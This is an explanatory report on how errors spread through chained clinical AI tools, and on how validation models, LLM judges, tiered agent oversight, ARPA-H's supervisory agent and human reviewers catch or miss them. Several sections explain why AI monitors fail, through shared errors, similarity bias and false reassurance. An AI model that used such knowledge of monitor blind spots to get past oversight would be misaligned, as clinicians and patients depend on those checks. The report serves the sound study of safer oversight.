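The main estimate of error growth in healthcare comes from a simulation. *Cascade Amplification in Administrative AI Pipelines* (preprint, April 2026) models five AI tools that handle scheduling, documentation, coding, billing and referrals in a primary care practice. It uses 1,000 synthetic patients and takes its error rates mostly from published studies. An amplification factor of 1 means that the tools' errors add up without growing or cancelling out. With documentation and coding alone, the factor was 0.50 because some errors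 cancelled out. With all five tools it was 1.01, and it rose to 2.25 when referrals also fed back into scheduling.

This result shows how a loop could make the combined error larger than the sum of the separate errors, given the links that the simulation assumes between the tools, but not how often that happens in a real practice. A pipeline that runs once in a fixed order has no loop, so the factor near 1 is more relevant to it. But many clinical pipelines have a loop through the medical record. If an LLM writes a note and the assessment model later reads it, an error in the note can re-enter the pipeline as evidence.

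In *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues ran systems of four small Qwen3 models on medical exam questions, school mathematics and general questions. A later model could pass on an earlier error, correct it, or replace a right answer with a wrong one. To predict which answers were wrong, the researchers trained a separate estimator on the messages between the models, giving different weights to messages from a model that was right and from one that was wrong.

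On the medical questions, the estimator's area under the curve was 0.49 to 0.53 for the smallest models, which is no better than guessing, and 0.69 to 0.79 for the largest. For the largest models, an older method that assumes an earlier error can only make things worse did about as well. In systems where each model saw only its predecessor's output, tracing risk back through the whole chain raised the average area under the curve across all three sets of questions from 0.631 to 0.655. The study suggests that the exchange between two models contains some clues about whether the final answer is wrong, but it does not measure how often errors spread. Because the estimator needs the later model's finished answer, a hospital could use it to decide which cases to send to a person, but not to stop the error from passing on.

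### Designing the handoff

The most direct remedy for anchoring is to hide the earlier conclusion from the next model. This also makes the two models' errors less likely to coincide, but it removes useful information when the conclusion is right. In Lopez and colleagues' results, a wrong conclusion lowered performance by 5.4 points on average, and a right one raised it by 20.4. As a rough rule, showing the conclusion therefore helps unless it is wrong more than 20.4 ÷ (20.4 + 5.4), or 79%, of the time. In the running example, 92% of the screening model's flags are wrong, but only 56% of the assessment model's are. This rule favors hiding the flag from the assessment model but showing the assessment to the validation model.

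The second half of that advice is doubtful. A validation model that copies a correct answer scores well but detects no errors, so the 20.4 points overstate the loss from hiding the earlier answer at that stage. A safer design has the validation model write its own answer from the record before seeing the earlier one. For every 10,000 patients screened, 349 reach the validation model, so a second reading of their records would cost about $28 at the eight cents per record used earlier.

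Hiding an earlier model's output from a later one is also never complete. A model that runs only on flagged patients in effect receives the flag, and the patient's record may already contain a note with another model's conclusion.

An easier alternative is to show the conclusion along with its uncertainty. When Lopez and colleagues told the models that the clinician was unsure, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash recovered the accuracy they had lost to wrong lists and kept the benefit of right ones. In small experiments by Shi and colleagues, a signal of uncertainty reduced the next model's overconfidence for every model they tried. They argue that a single number is a poor signal because it does not show why the earlier model was unsure, and they propose passing on part of that model's internal state instead. That would work only between compatible models, and a physician could not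 read it.

For the 71-year-old woman, a plain handoff could give the score as 0.64, with the time, the model's version, the threshold of 0.50, and the share of flagged patients at this hospital who turn out to have sepsis. This wording prevents a reader from taking the score for a probability. It takes a few dozen words, but the hospital has to update the share whenever its threshold or mix of patients changes.

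Passing on the raw record protects against dropped facts, because the blood thinner is still there for the next model to find, but it also gives that model more text to process. *LProp* (2026) describes the same tradeoff in general terms, in which a compact handoff loses detail about uncertainty and a full one requires more input. In the triage study by Srirag and colleagues, the models did worse with the whole conversation than with the structured record. A sensible handoff might contain the structured fields and the original notes, with any AI summary placed last.

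Running a model several times can reduce how often it copies a clinician's bad advice. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. This cut the repetition of a clinician's potentially fatal suggestions from 32.1% to 5.3%, but took twenty times as much computation. The method doesn't remove mistakes that the model repeats in every run.

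If the source of each fact is kept, later stages can check it. Each statement would carry a link to the original passage, its time and unit, and a mark showing whether a person or a model wrote it. The validation model could then discount a diagnosis whose only source is an earlier model's note. The main burden is software and record-keeping, and the mark becomes unreliable once a clinician edits and signs an AI draft. An accurate quotation can also mislead. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues audited, the clinician explicitly withdrew a treatment, but two of the products recorded it as given. A link to the sentence that first proposed the treatment would have seemed to confirm the error, so the link has to include what came after.

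When a stage is missing, the software should make the failure obvious. It should store "not run", "not enough data" and "low risk" as different results, and never replace a missing score with a number. A later model also needs to be allowed to answer that it lacks information. Otherwise it must either guess or break its instructions, as the diagnosis model did in Bedi and colleagues' chain. Reporting failures takes staff time, and if a hospital sent every "indeterminate" result from COMPOSER to a nurse, for example, the nurses would soon start ignoring them. The software could first retry when new results arrive and call a person only if the gap persists. If a later stage can send a case back to an earlier one, allowing only one return before the case goes to a person would stop an error from circulating.

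## The validation model and shared errors

In the invented case of the 71-year-old woman, the validation model removed a claim about a positive blood culture because the laboratory had not reported a result. Comparing claims with the record is one of several checks a validation model can run. These checks range from fixed rules, which always give the same answer for the same input, to an LLM's opinion of the whole assessment.

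### What a validation model can check

Fixed rules are the most dependable check. Software can compare a dose with a safe limit, a drug with the patient's list of allergies, or a temperature with the range possible in a living person. A pharmacist can read such a rule and predict what it will do. An allergy rule stops an order for penicillin when the record lists a penicillin allergy, but it doesn't help if nobody recorded the allergy. A dose rule approves a correct dose of an antibiotic even if the patient has no infection.

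In a source check, an LLM splits the assessment into separate claims and looks for each one in the record. This catches invented test results like those in Bedi and colleagues' chains, but it misses omissions. If the assessment of the man with the head injury leaves out his blood thinner, every sentence in it can still be true. A hospital could also run the check in reverse, with a list of facts that every assessment must mention if they are in the record, but the list would cover only the dangers someone had thought of. A source check also can't detect a mistake in the record itself or a poor conclusion drawn from true facts.

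Another option is to have an independent model write its own assessment from the record and compare it with the first model's. This can catch omissions and poor reasoning, but a disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, and there may be many disagreements. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested twelve LLMs on 2,576 medical exam questions, and average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when they removed the answer choices. Diagnosing from a record is more like answering without choices, so a second model could well disagree with many correct assessments.

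The loosest check is an LLM's overall judgement of whether the assessment is reasonable and safe. This check could catch a danger that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a plan to give a lot of fluid to a patient whose old notes describe a weak heart. But the judgement has no fixed criteria and may change from one run to the next. The LLM also uses the same kind of reasoning it is checking, so whatever misled the assessment model may mislead it too.

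A hospital can combine these checks, with the rules first because they cost almost nothing and the LLM's judgement last.

### Blocking, flagging and reopening cases

A validation model's effect also depends on what the hospital lets it do. It might block an alert, or only attach a warning to it. It might also reopen cases that an earlier model dismissed.

In the running example, the assessment model forwards 349 of the 10,000 patients, 153 of whom have the condition. It dismisses another 1,791, 27 of whom have the condition. Suppose the validation model also reads the dismissed cases, with a stricter threshold at which it finds 60% of the true cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It then reopens 104 cases, 16 of which have the condition.

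| What the validation model may do | Alerts the clinician gets | True cases among them | True cases missed, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (two stages only) | 349 | 153 | 47 |
| Attach warnings | 349, of which 106 have a warning | 153 | 47 |
| Block alerts | 243 | 145 | 55 |
| Block alerts and reopen dismissed cases | 347 | 161 | 39 |

Only a validation model that can reopen cases reduces the number of missed patients. A model that blocks alerts increases the number, because it wrongly blocks eight true cases. Adding warnings to alerts doesn't change the number by itself, but a physician who ignores every alert with a warning misses the same eight patients.

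Reopening means reading 1,791 more records, which costs only about $143 at the eight cents per record used earlier. It still can't recover the 20 patients whom the screening model dismissed unless the validation model also reads the other 7,860 records, which would make it a second screening model.

The 60% figure is probably too high, because the 27 patients are the ones the assessment model got wrong. If the validation model found only 20% of them, it would recover five. The pipeline would then miss 50 patients, which is worse than having no validation model.

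### When the checker makes the same mistake

In the same way, shared errors make the validation model block fewer false alarms. The running example assumes that it removes half of the 196 false alarms it receives, but two models have already wrongly flagged these patients. If the validation model reads the same notes and removes only 20% of the false alarms, 157 reach the clinician along with the 145 true cases. The positive predictive value is then 48%, compared with 60% in the running example and 44% without a validation model. The validation model removes about five false alarms for each true case it loses, instead of 13. The covariance in the earlier formulas represents this effect.

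When the check is agreement with a second model, the share of wrong answers that pass is:

Share that pass = P(second model wrong, given the first is wrong) × P(same wrong answer, given both are wrong)

Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of questions and each question has three wrong options. If the errors were independent and the wrong choices random, about 3% of the first model's mistakes would pass the check (10% × 1/3). If the second model is instead wrong on 40% of the questions the first got wrong, and picks the same wrong option 60% of the time, 24% pass. A yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has sepsis, has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree, and 40% pass.

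### How often LLMs share errors

The 60% in this example comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared the answers of 71 LLMs to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on general subjects. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. For a second set of 349 LLMs, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

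Buying the two models from different companies helps only a little. With other factors held equal, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often in the first set and 7 points more often in the second. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even across companies. A hospital that picks the two best models on the market may therefore get two that tend to make the same mistakes.

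Some of this agreement may not be error. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's full set of 3,076 medical questions, all twelve models missed 107. If their errors were independent, they would almost certainly not have all missed even one. On 94 of the 107, at least eight models chose the same answer. But when the researchers had a newer LLM, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the official answers, it judged 65 of the 107 to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. Claude may make the same mistakes as the twelve models, but its audit suggests that many of these shared "errors" were reasonable answers to flawed questions.

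Additional models bring little independent information to a vote. A majority vote of all twelve models was right on 88.0% of the questions, and the best single model on 88.3%. Even the best four-model committee, which the researchers identified after seeing the results, reached only 89.4%, at about three times the cost of the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in law. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote can't identify which one.

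The measurement closest to clinical work comes from radiology. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested 34 LLMs on 200 written radiology questions. A radiologist had marked which wrong answers could seriously harm a patient. The researchers also formed four teams of three models that answered by vote. On average, all three models in a team chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions, rising to 6.5% when the software first retrieved passages from a radiology reference site.

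The teams' overall error rates were about 17% without the passages and 14.5% with them, so all three models gave the same wrong answer in about a third of the errors without the passages and almost half with them. A check that relied on agreement would have approved all of these unanimous errors. Retrieval made the teams more accurate, but it may also have made their remaining errors more alike, since every model read the same passages.

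A model's confidence was a poor warning of dangerous errors. Wind and colleagues measured confidence by how consistently a model answered the same question when asked repeatedly. It averaged 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for wrong answers that could cause serious harm. A hospital that set a cut-off between these averages would let many dangerous answers through or send many correct ones for review.

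Better evidence helped far more than extra models. When the models received a short explanation that clinicians wrote for each question, average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1%, and the rate of high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. The clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote the explanations, so this is an upper limit on the gain from better evidence. Still, it suggests that a validation model with a new source of information, such as a repeat blood test or a pharmacy record, would help more than a different model reading the same notes.

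### LLMs as judges

An LLM that judges another model's answers tends to favour models like itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied the simplest case, in which the judge marks an answer as correct if it matches the judge's own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted mistakes they shared. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own were wrong. A cheap validation model could therefore reject correct answers from a stronger assessment model.

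Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges that read free-text answers and ruled them right or wrong, without seeing the official answer. They measured how similar two models were from their answers to the same questions in multiple-choice form:

Similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

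Chance agreement means the agreement of two independent models with the same accuracies, so two good models don't count as similar just because both are usually right. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5 72B rated the smaller Qwen2.5 7B correct on 71% of questions and Llama 3.1 70B on 67%, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

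The bias was stronger for small judges, which is a reason not to choose a small validation model to save money. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Both studies date from 2025, but the medical results from 2026 give no sign that newer models avoid the problem.

### Tiered Agentic Oversight

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built one of the most developed research systems for having LLMs check one another in medicine. It imitates a hospital's hierarchy, with LLM agents in the roles of nurse, physician and specialist. An agent here is an LLM with a role and a set of instructions. A case goes through the system as follows:

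1. A recruiting agent reads the case and chooses which roles it needs.
2. A routing agent assigns each role to one of three tiers and sends the case to the tier where review should start.
3. Each agent in that tier gives a risk level from low to critical, a confidence between 0 and 1, its reasoning, and a yes or no on whether to escalate.
4. The case moves up if any agent says yes or if the tier as a whole agrees to escalate. The next tier can refuse the case and return it with comments.
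5. A final agent reads all the opinions and writes the decision.

Because one agent's vote is enough, this rule makes a tier less likely to miss cases. Some of that advantage is lost because a case moves up only if the next tier also agrees.

The researchers compared the system with ten other methods, including single models, voting and debate between models. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model:

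| Benchmark | What it tests | Tiered system | Next best |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSafetyBench | Handling of unethical medical requests | 4.85 | 4.81 |
| Red teaming | Appropriate answers to prompts meant to cause failures | 64.6 | 60.6 |
| SafetyBench | Knowledge of physical and mental health | 92.0 | 91.3 |
| Medical Triage | Decisions that fit a given set of ethical values | 62.0 | 57.1 |
| MM-SafetyBench | Resistance to harmful combinations of text and images | 90.3 | 89.2 |

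The system came first on all five benchmarks, but on three of them (MedSafetyBench, SafetyBench and MM-SafetyBench) its lead over the next-best method was smaller than the margin of error reported for at least one of the two. The clearest result was on the triage benchmark. Despite its name, that benchmark tests whether a model can choose the action that suits a decision-maker with particular values when resources are scarce, not whether it can judge how urgently a patient needs care. None of the five benchmarks tests whether one model can find a mistake in another's diagnosis, which a validation stage needs to do.

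Kim, Jeong and colleagues removed one tier at a time and tested the system on MedSafetyBench. Performance fell most without the first tier and least without the third. The comparison is uneven, because the first tier had three agents and the third had one, but a separate experiment also suggests that the first tier matters most. Putting the strongest models in the first tier and weaker ones above it worked almost as well as using the strongest model everywhere, and the reverse order did worse. These results are evidence against the usual design, which puts the cheapest model first, and they fit the rule that later stages can't recover what the first one dismisses. They are weaker evidence against putting a cheap model first in a sepsis screen that reads vital signs every hour, where a large language model has no obvious advantage.

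In a small study with clinicians, the system's accuracy on triage cases rose from 40% to 60% when it received their feedback. This supports human review more than automated checking. The 40% is far below the 62.0 on the benchmark, so the study probably used harder cases. The system usually requested human review when its agents were confident and rated the risk as high, not when they were unsure. That is sensible if confidence is as poor a guide to errors as it was in the radiology study.

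All the tests used written benchmark questions, not patients. The system recruits its agents once, at the start, so if a case turns out to involve the kidneys, no kidney specialist can join later. The models, o3 and two versions of Gemini, date from 2025, and a single newer model might match the whole system. LLMs graded the answers on two of the benchmarks, and one of the graders, Gemini 1.5 Flash, is from the same family as the model under test. This could have inflated the scores, but probably for all the methods in the table, since they used the same underlying model.

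### False reassurance

The main reason to automate validation is volume. At ten minutes each, checking the 349 assessments in the running example by hand would take about 58 hours. Software can compare every claim in every assessment with the record, and it checks the last assessment the same way as the first. It can also log what it checked, which a busy physician rarely does.

The argument against adding a validation model is that clinicians may check less carefully because of it. Suppose the assessment model makes 100 mistakes, and a physician working alone catches 80 of them. The hospital then adds a validation model that catches half of the 100. If the physician remains as careful as before, 10 mistakes get through. But if the physician trusts the alerts that passed the check and catches only 60% of the remaining 50 mistakes, 20 get through, the same number as without the validation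 model.

Shared errors make this worse, because the mistakes that pass validation are often ones that all the models agree on. Wind and colleagues point out that users would feel the most false reassurance on questions where the models share an error. The remaining mistakes may also be harder for a physician to spot, since the validator has already removed the obvious ones.

Part of the remedy is to label alerts with what the validator actually checked. Physicians may trust a diagnosis marked "verified" when the software has only matched some sentences to the notes. A label such as "Statements match the record; diagnosis not checked" would be more useful. A hospital could also limit the validator to reopening cases and attaching specific warnings, with no mark of approval on the alerts that pass. Physicians would then have less reason to relax their own scrutiny, though a missing warning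 can also reassure them.

### ADVOCATE's supervisory agent

The largest public attempt to build a validation stage is ADVOCATE, a four-year, $62.7 million programme of ARPA-H, the US agency that funds ambitious health research. It will pay for an AI agent that manages patients with heart failure or a past heart attack between clinic visits and can change some of their prescriptions. A separate supervisory agent will monitor it. The programme manager, Haider Warraich, expects the supervisory agent to be harder to build, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*.

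ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) requires the supervisory agent to read the patient's messages and the clinical agent's output, then estimate the output's accuracy and uncertainty and the risk to the patient. It must then let the output proceed or send it to a clinician. If the clinical agent's reasoning deteriorates, the supervisory agent must trigger a hard stop and switch it to a safe mode. It must also assess the risks of inaction, so it should catch cases where the clinical agent wrongly did nothing. On paper, it can therefore block outputs, warn clinicians and reopen cases. It must also work for any disease, keep full logs and qualify with the FDA as a tool for evaluating other devices.

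ARPA-H wants the supervisory agent to end the practice of clinicians approving each output before it takes effect, although the health systems in the programme must still require approval in high-risk situations. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* states that "more automation is preferred" for both agents.

The ARPA-H programme requires different teams to develop and train the two agents independently, partly to keep the supervisory agent from just agreeing with the clinical one. But it excludes proposals to build a foundation model, the large general model underneath an agent, from scratch. Both agents will therefore start from existing models, possibly the same one, and both teams will use records from the same health systems. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so using separate teams may not be enough to prevent shared errors.

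The accuracy targets are also easier to meet than they look. By the end of the second year, the supervisory agent must score above 95% at judging whether the clinical agent is accurate, and above 97% at judging how urgent a case is and how risky the intervention. The solicitation gives each target as a single percentage, without separating missed errors from false alarms. The clinical agent's limit for serious errors is 3%. If it made 300 serious errors in 10,000 outputs, a supervisory agent that approved everything would be right 97% of the time. A supervisory agent that caught 95% of the errors would miss 15, but if it shared one in five of the clinical agent's errors, it would miss at least 60. ARPA-H expects an outside evaluator to help refine the measures, so it could still set a separate target for missed errors.

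ARPA-H has since chosen Stanford University to build the supervisory agent. Stanford's design first runs the checks that need the least computing, starting with a filter for unusual cases and then fixed rules. An auditing agent that needs much more computing runs last and gives its reasons claim by claim, which a clinician can inspect. Updoc, one of three companies building clinical agents, is putting a validator inside its product. Its LLM talks to the patient, but every action must pass a set of rules written by clinicians before the software carries it out.

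In the programme's main studies, patients will first use the supervisory agent in the third year, when health systems will randomly assign them to the AI system or to usual care. The trial should show whether the two agents together are safe and useful. It won't show what the supervisory agent adds, because no group of patients will have the clinical agent without it.

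## The human reviewer's place in the pipeline

ARPA-H hopes clinicians will stop approving each output. What patients would lose depends on what that approval achieves, which varies with where in the pipeline the clinician reviews.

### Where a clinician can stand

Ten minutes, the figure used earlier, is a fair allowance for investigating an alert. Judging a case on a screen, with the assessment already written, might take five. At that rate, the running example of 10,000 patients, 200 of whom have the condition, produces these workloads:

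| What the clinician reviews | Cases | Hours | Patients with the condition whom the clinician never sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every screening flag | 2,140 | 178 | 20 |
| The output of every stage | 2,732 | 228 | 20 |
| The final alerts only | 243 | 20 | 55 |
| Cases on which the assessment and validation models disagree | 210 | 18 | 176 |
| A random 5% of all patients | 500 | 42 | 190 |

Reviewing only the final alerts saves 158 hours, about four working weeks, but the hospital misses the 35 patients whom the screening model correctly flagged and the later models dismissed. Finding them would take four and a half hours of review per patient, assuming the clinician recognised every one among 2,140 cases, most of them false alarms.

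Reviewing the output of every stage adds 50 hours of work but covers no additional patients. It could stop an error before it affects the next model's output, but a clinician who has already read all 2,140 flagged cases has little need for the later models.

The row for disagreements assumes that the validation model can reopen cases as well as block them. In the earlier example, the validation model rejects 106 of the 349 cases the assessment model forwarded and reopens 104 that it dismissed. These 210 cases include 24 patients with the condition, so reviewing them is a good use of the clinician's time. The danger is in the cases where the models agree, because no clinician reviews them. The 243 agreed alerts take effect although 98 are false, and 11 patients with the condition are missed because both models dismissed them. Models often make the same mistakes, so these errors may be the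 hardest to eliminate.

Reviewing only uncertain cases has a similar weakness, because a model can be confident and wrong. Jia, Evans, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose letting software act alone on cases that meet set criteria and support a clinician on the rest. They expect this to save review time and perform better than having people and AI work together on every case. The result would depend on the criteria, since nobody would review the software's errors on cases that met them.

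An auditor who reads a random 5% of all records would see about three of the 55 missed patients, so auditing is a very poor way to rescue people. But it is the only arrangement in the table that includes patients the screening model cleared, so only auditing can show how many of them had the condition.

### When reviewers follow wrong advice

These workloads don't measure how well the clinician reviews. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when their own judgement or the evidence should have stopped them. Researchers first described it in aviation.

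The clearest early experiment in medicine is from 2023. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, which did not exist. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

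| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The middle column includes any help the radiologists got from correct suggestions, so the gap overstates how far wrong suggestions lowered their performance below its unaided level. A hospital would also be unlikely to keep a product that was wrong on 30% of cases. But rarer errors might each do more harm, because radiologists would have less reason to expect them.

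Warning physicians about the problem doesn't remove it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an LLM's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

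Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, physicians in the flawed group lost an average of about 28 points on each flawed case. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the software, so this average includes people who ignored it. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

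The effect was smaller among pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), who judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with AI, they switched to the software's side of the 25% line 67 times. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and overturned a correct judgement 38 times, or in about 7% of all assessments. This rate understates how readily people give in to bad advice, because the 560 include cases where the advice was right. Time pressure did not change the rate but made the resulting estimates less accurate. The researchers had excluded too much data by this point to test these patterns, so they could only describe them.

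### When reviewers ignore right advice

A reviewer can also reject an output that is correct. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases. Those with access to an LLM had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The LLM on its own scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may have asked it poor questions, but having access to it clearly helped them little.

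Later trials found larger benefits. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two of them. In one, physicians using GPT-4 managed patients' care better but more slowly than those without it. In the other, a 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave its opinion before or after the physician. Physicians working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both errors in the same people. They built CORA, an LLM that looks up and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, read CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

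In 171 decisions the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, and physicians adopted its answer in 110 of them (64.3%). In 48 decisions the physician was right and CORA was wrong, and physicians kept their own answer in 31 (64.6%). Physicians made 61 errors by rejecting good advice and 17 by following bad advice, because CORA was right much more often than it was wrong. Errors from following bad advice would make up a larger share for someone reviewing a screening model's flags, 92% of which are wrong in the running example.

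CORA's citations made physicians more likely to accept its answers, right or wrong. Physicians adopted a correct answer 76.9% of the time when they judged that at least one source supported it, compared with 34.0% when they saw no support. When CORA was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought a source supported CORA's answer.

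The physicians rated the sources themselves, so those already persuaded by the answer may have rated its sources more favorably. The numbers are also small. Still, the finding is a concern for any pipeline that attaches quotations to its claims, as the assessment of the 71-year-old woman did. If that assessment had wrongly diagnosed sepsis, it would still have included real sentences from her notes about burning on urination.

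### Whether anyone acts on a flag

A reviewer can only accept or reject a flag they notice. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of showing the same flag at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The model used diagnoses, medicines, past visits and demographic data to estimate each patient's risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. Between August 2022 and February 2023 it ran at check-in for 7,732 visits to neurology clinics, which didn't screen everyone for suicide risk. In the 596 visits where the estimated risk was at least 2%, the software randomly showed either a pop-up that interrupted the clinician or a passive notice in the patient's summary panel. Hovering over the notice opened the same pop-up.

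| | Pop-up | Passive notice |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Assessment documented in the notes | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The model, the threshold and the clinics were the same, so the difference must come from the form of the alert. The passive notice may have had no effect, because clinicians in the same clinics had documented an assessment in 8% of comparable visits a year earlier, when there was no alert.

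As an illustration, suppose clinicians responded to the running example's alerts at the same rates. Of 145 patients the pipeline correctly flagged, about 61 would get help if the alerts were pop-ups and about six if they were passive notices. Switching from passive notices to pop-ups would matter more than any plausible improvement to the models.

The trial also shows that a click is weak evidence that a clinician assessed the patient. Nearly half of the clinicians' decisions to assess a patient had no corresponding assessment in the notes. Some clinicians probably asked the questions without writing down the answers, but a hospital that counted clicks instead of documented assessments would have nearly doubled its apparent success.

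Whether the pop-ups helped patients is unknown. Walsh and colleagues found no record of suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or related hospital visits in either group within 30 days. The model's estimates implied that about 19 of the 561 patients would attempt suicide. Either the model greatly overestimated the risk in these clinics, or the hospital's records missed events that happened elsewhere.

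Pop-ups also interrupt work, and staff stop reading them if they are frequent. Walsh told AJMC (2025) that health systems need to balance the effectiveness of interruptive alerts "against their potential downsides". The later stages of a pipeline can reduce the number of pop-ups. In the running example, a pop-up for every screening flag would interrupt care for 21% of patients, compared with 2.4% if only final alerts triggered one. That is a smaller share than the 8% of visits that qualified at Vanderbilt.

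What an alert contains also affects the reviewer's judgment. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases with CT or MRI images, using LLM advice in different formats. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, and a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. A reader can look for the weak step in an argument, which a list doesn't allow. Explanations can also mislead. *AI Consilium* cites a study in which explanations that contained errors made physicians agree more with a suggested diagnosis.

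*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that added a warning to LLM recommendations. In it, 72 physicians trained in AI received six cases with optional ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three LLMs of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

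The three LLMs acted as a validation model that warned the physician without blocking anything. The test was easy for them because the researchers had planted the errors, and the three LLMs were not especially likely to make the same ones. If ChatGPT had made its own mistake, it might well have misled the other models too, and the physician would have seen a green light.

### Approving a drafted plan

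In the experiments so far, a physician solved a case with AI advice to hand. Some newer systems are designed around review from the start, with the software doing the work up to the point of decision. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested such a design with AMIE, a medical conversation system from Google. It works as follows:

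1. An LLM interviews the patient by text, forms a provisional list of diagnoses and asks further questions to distinguish between them.
2. A second LLM checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain a diagnosis or treatment advice for that patient.
3. Once the interview is over, another LLM writes a structured note and drafts a message to the patient with the diagnosis and next steps.
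4. A primary care physician opens the case later, in an interface that shows the transcript, the note and the message side by side. The physician can edit the text, then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, a group of early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same interviews under the same restrictions. Twenty experienced physicians reviewed the cases without knowing who had done each interview.

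Reviewers approved the message in 56 of AMIE's 60 cases, with or without edits. Independent physicians rated the overall result as good in 68.3% of AMIE's cases and in at most 43.3% of the clinicians' cases. Reviewing an AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text-based consultation took in an earlier study.

The review itself added little. Although the physicians had the transcript, had time and could refuse, their edits improved the list of diagnoses in only four scenarios and made it worse in 13. The independent raters considered the reviewer's decision appropriate in only half of AMIE's cases. When they considered it inappropriate, it was mostly because the reviewer hadn't edited the notes properly, and rarely because the reviewer had lacked information.

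Vedadi and colleagues note that their study doesn't reproduce existing practice and probably underestimates clinicians, who had never worked this way before. AMIE's list of diagnoses already included the correct one in 91.7% of scenarios, so edits had more opportunity to make the list worse than better. The checking model in step 2 also let individual medical advice through in 10% of consultations.

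A physician who reviews later can handle cases in batches. That works for a clinic patient who can wait until the afternoon for an answer, but not for the 71-year-old woman with possible sepsis.

### Utah's step from approval to samples

Utah is testing how far physician review of AI prescriptions can be reduced. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot that began in October 2026, in which software from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments from a short list of creams and gels. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the software's decisions after it has made them. After that, they check a weekly sample.

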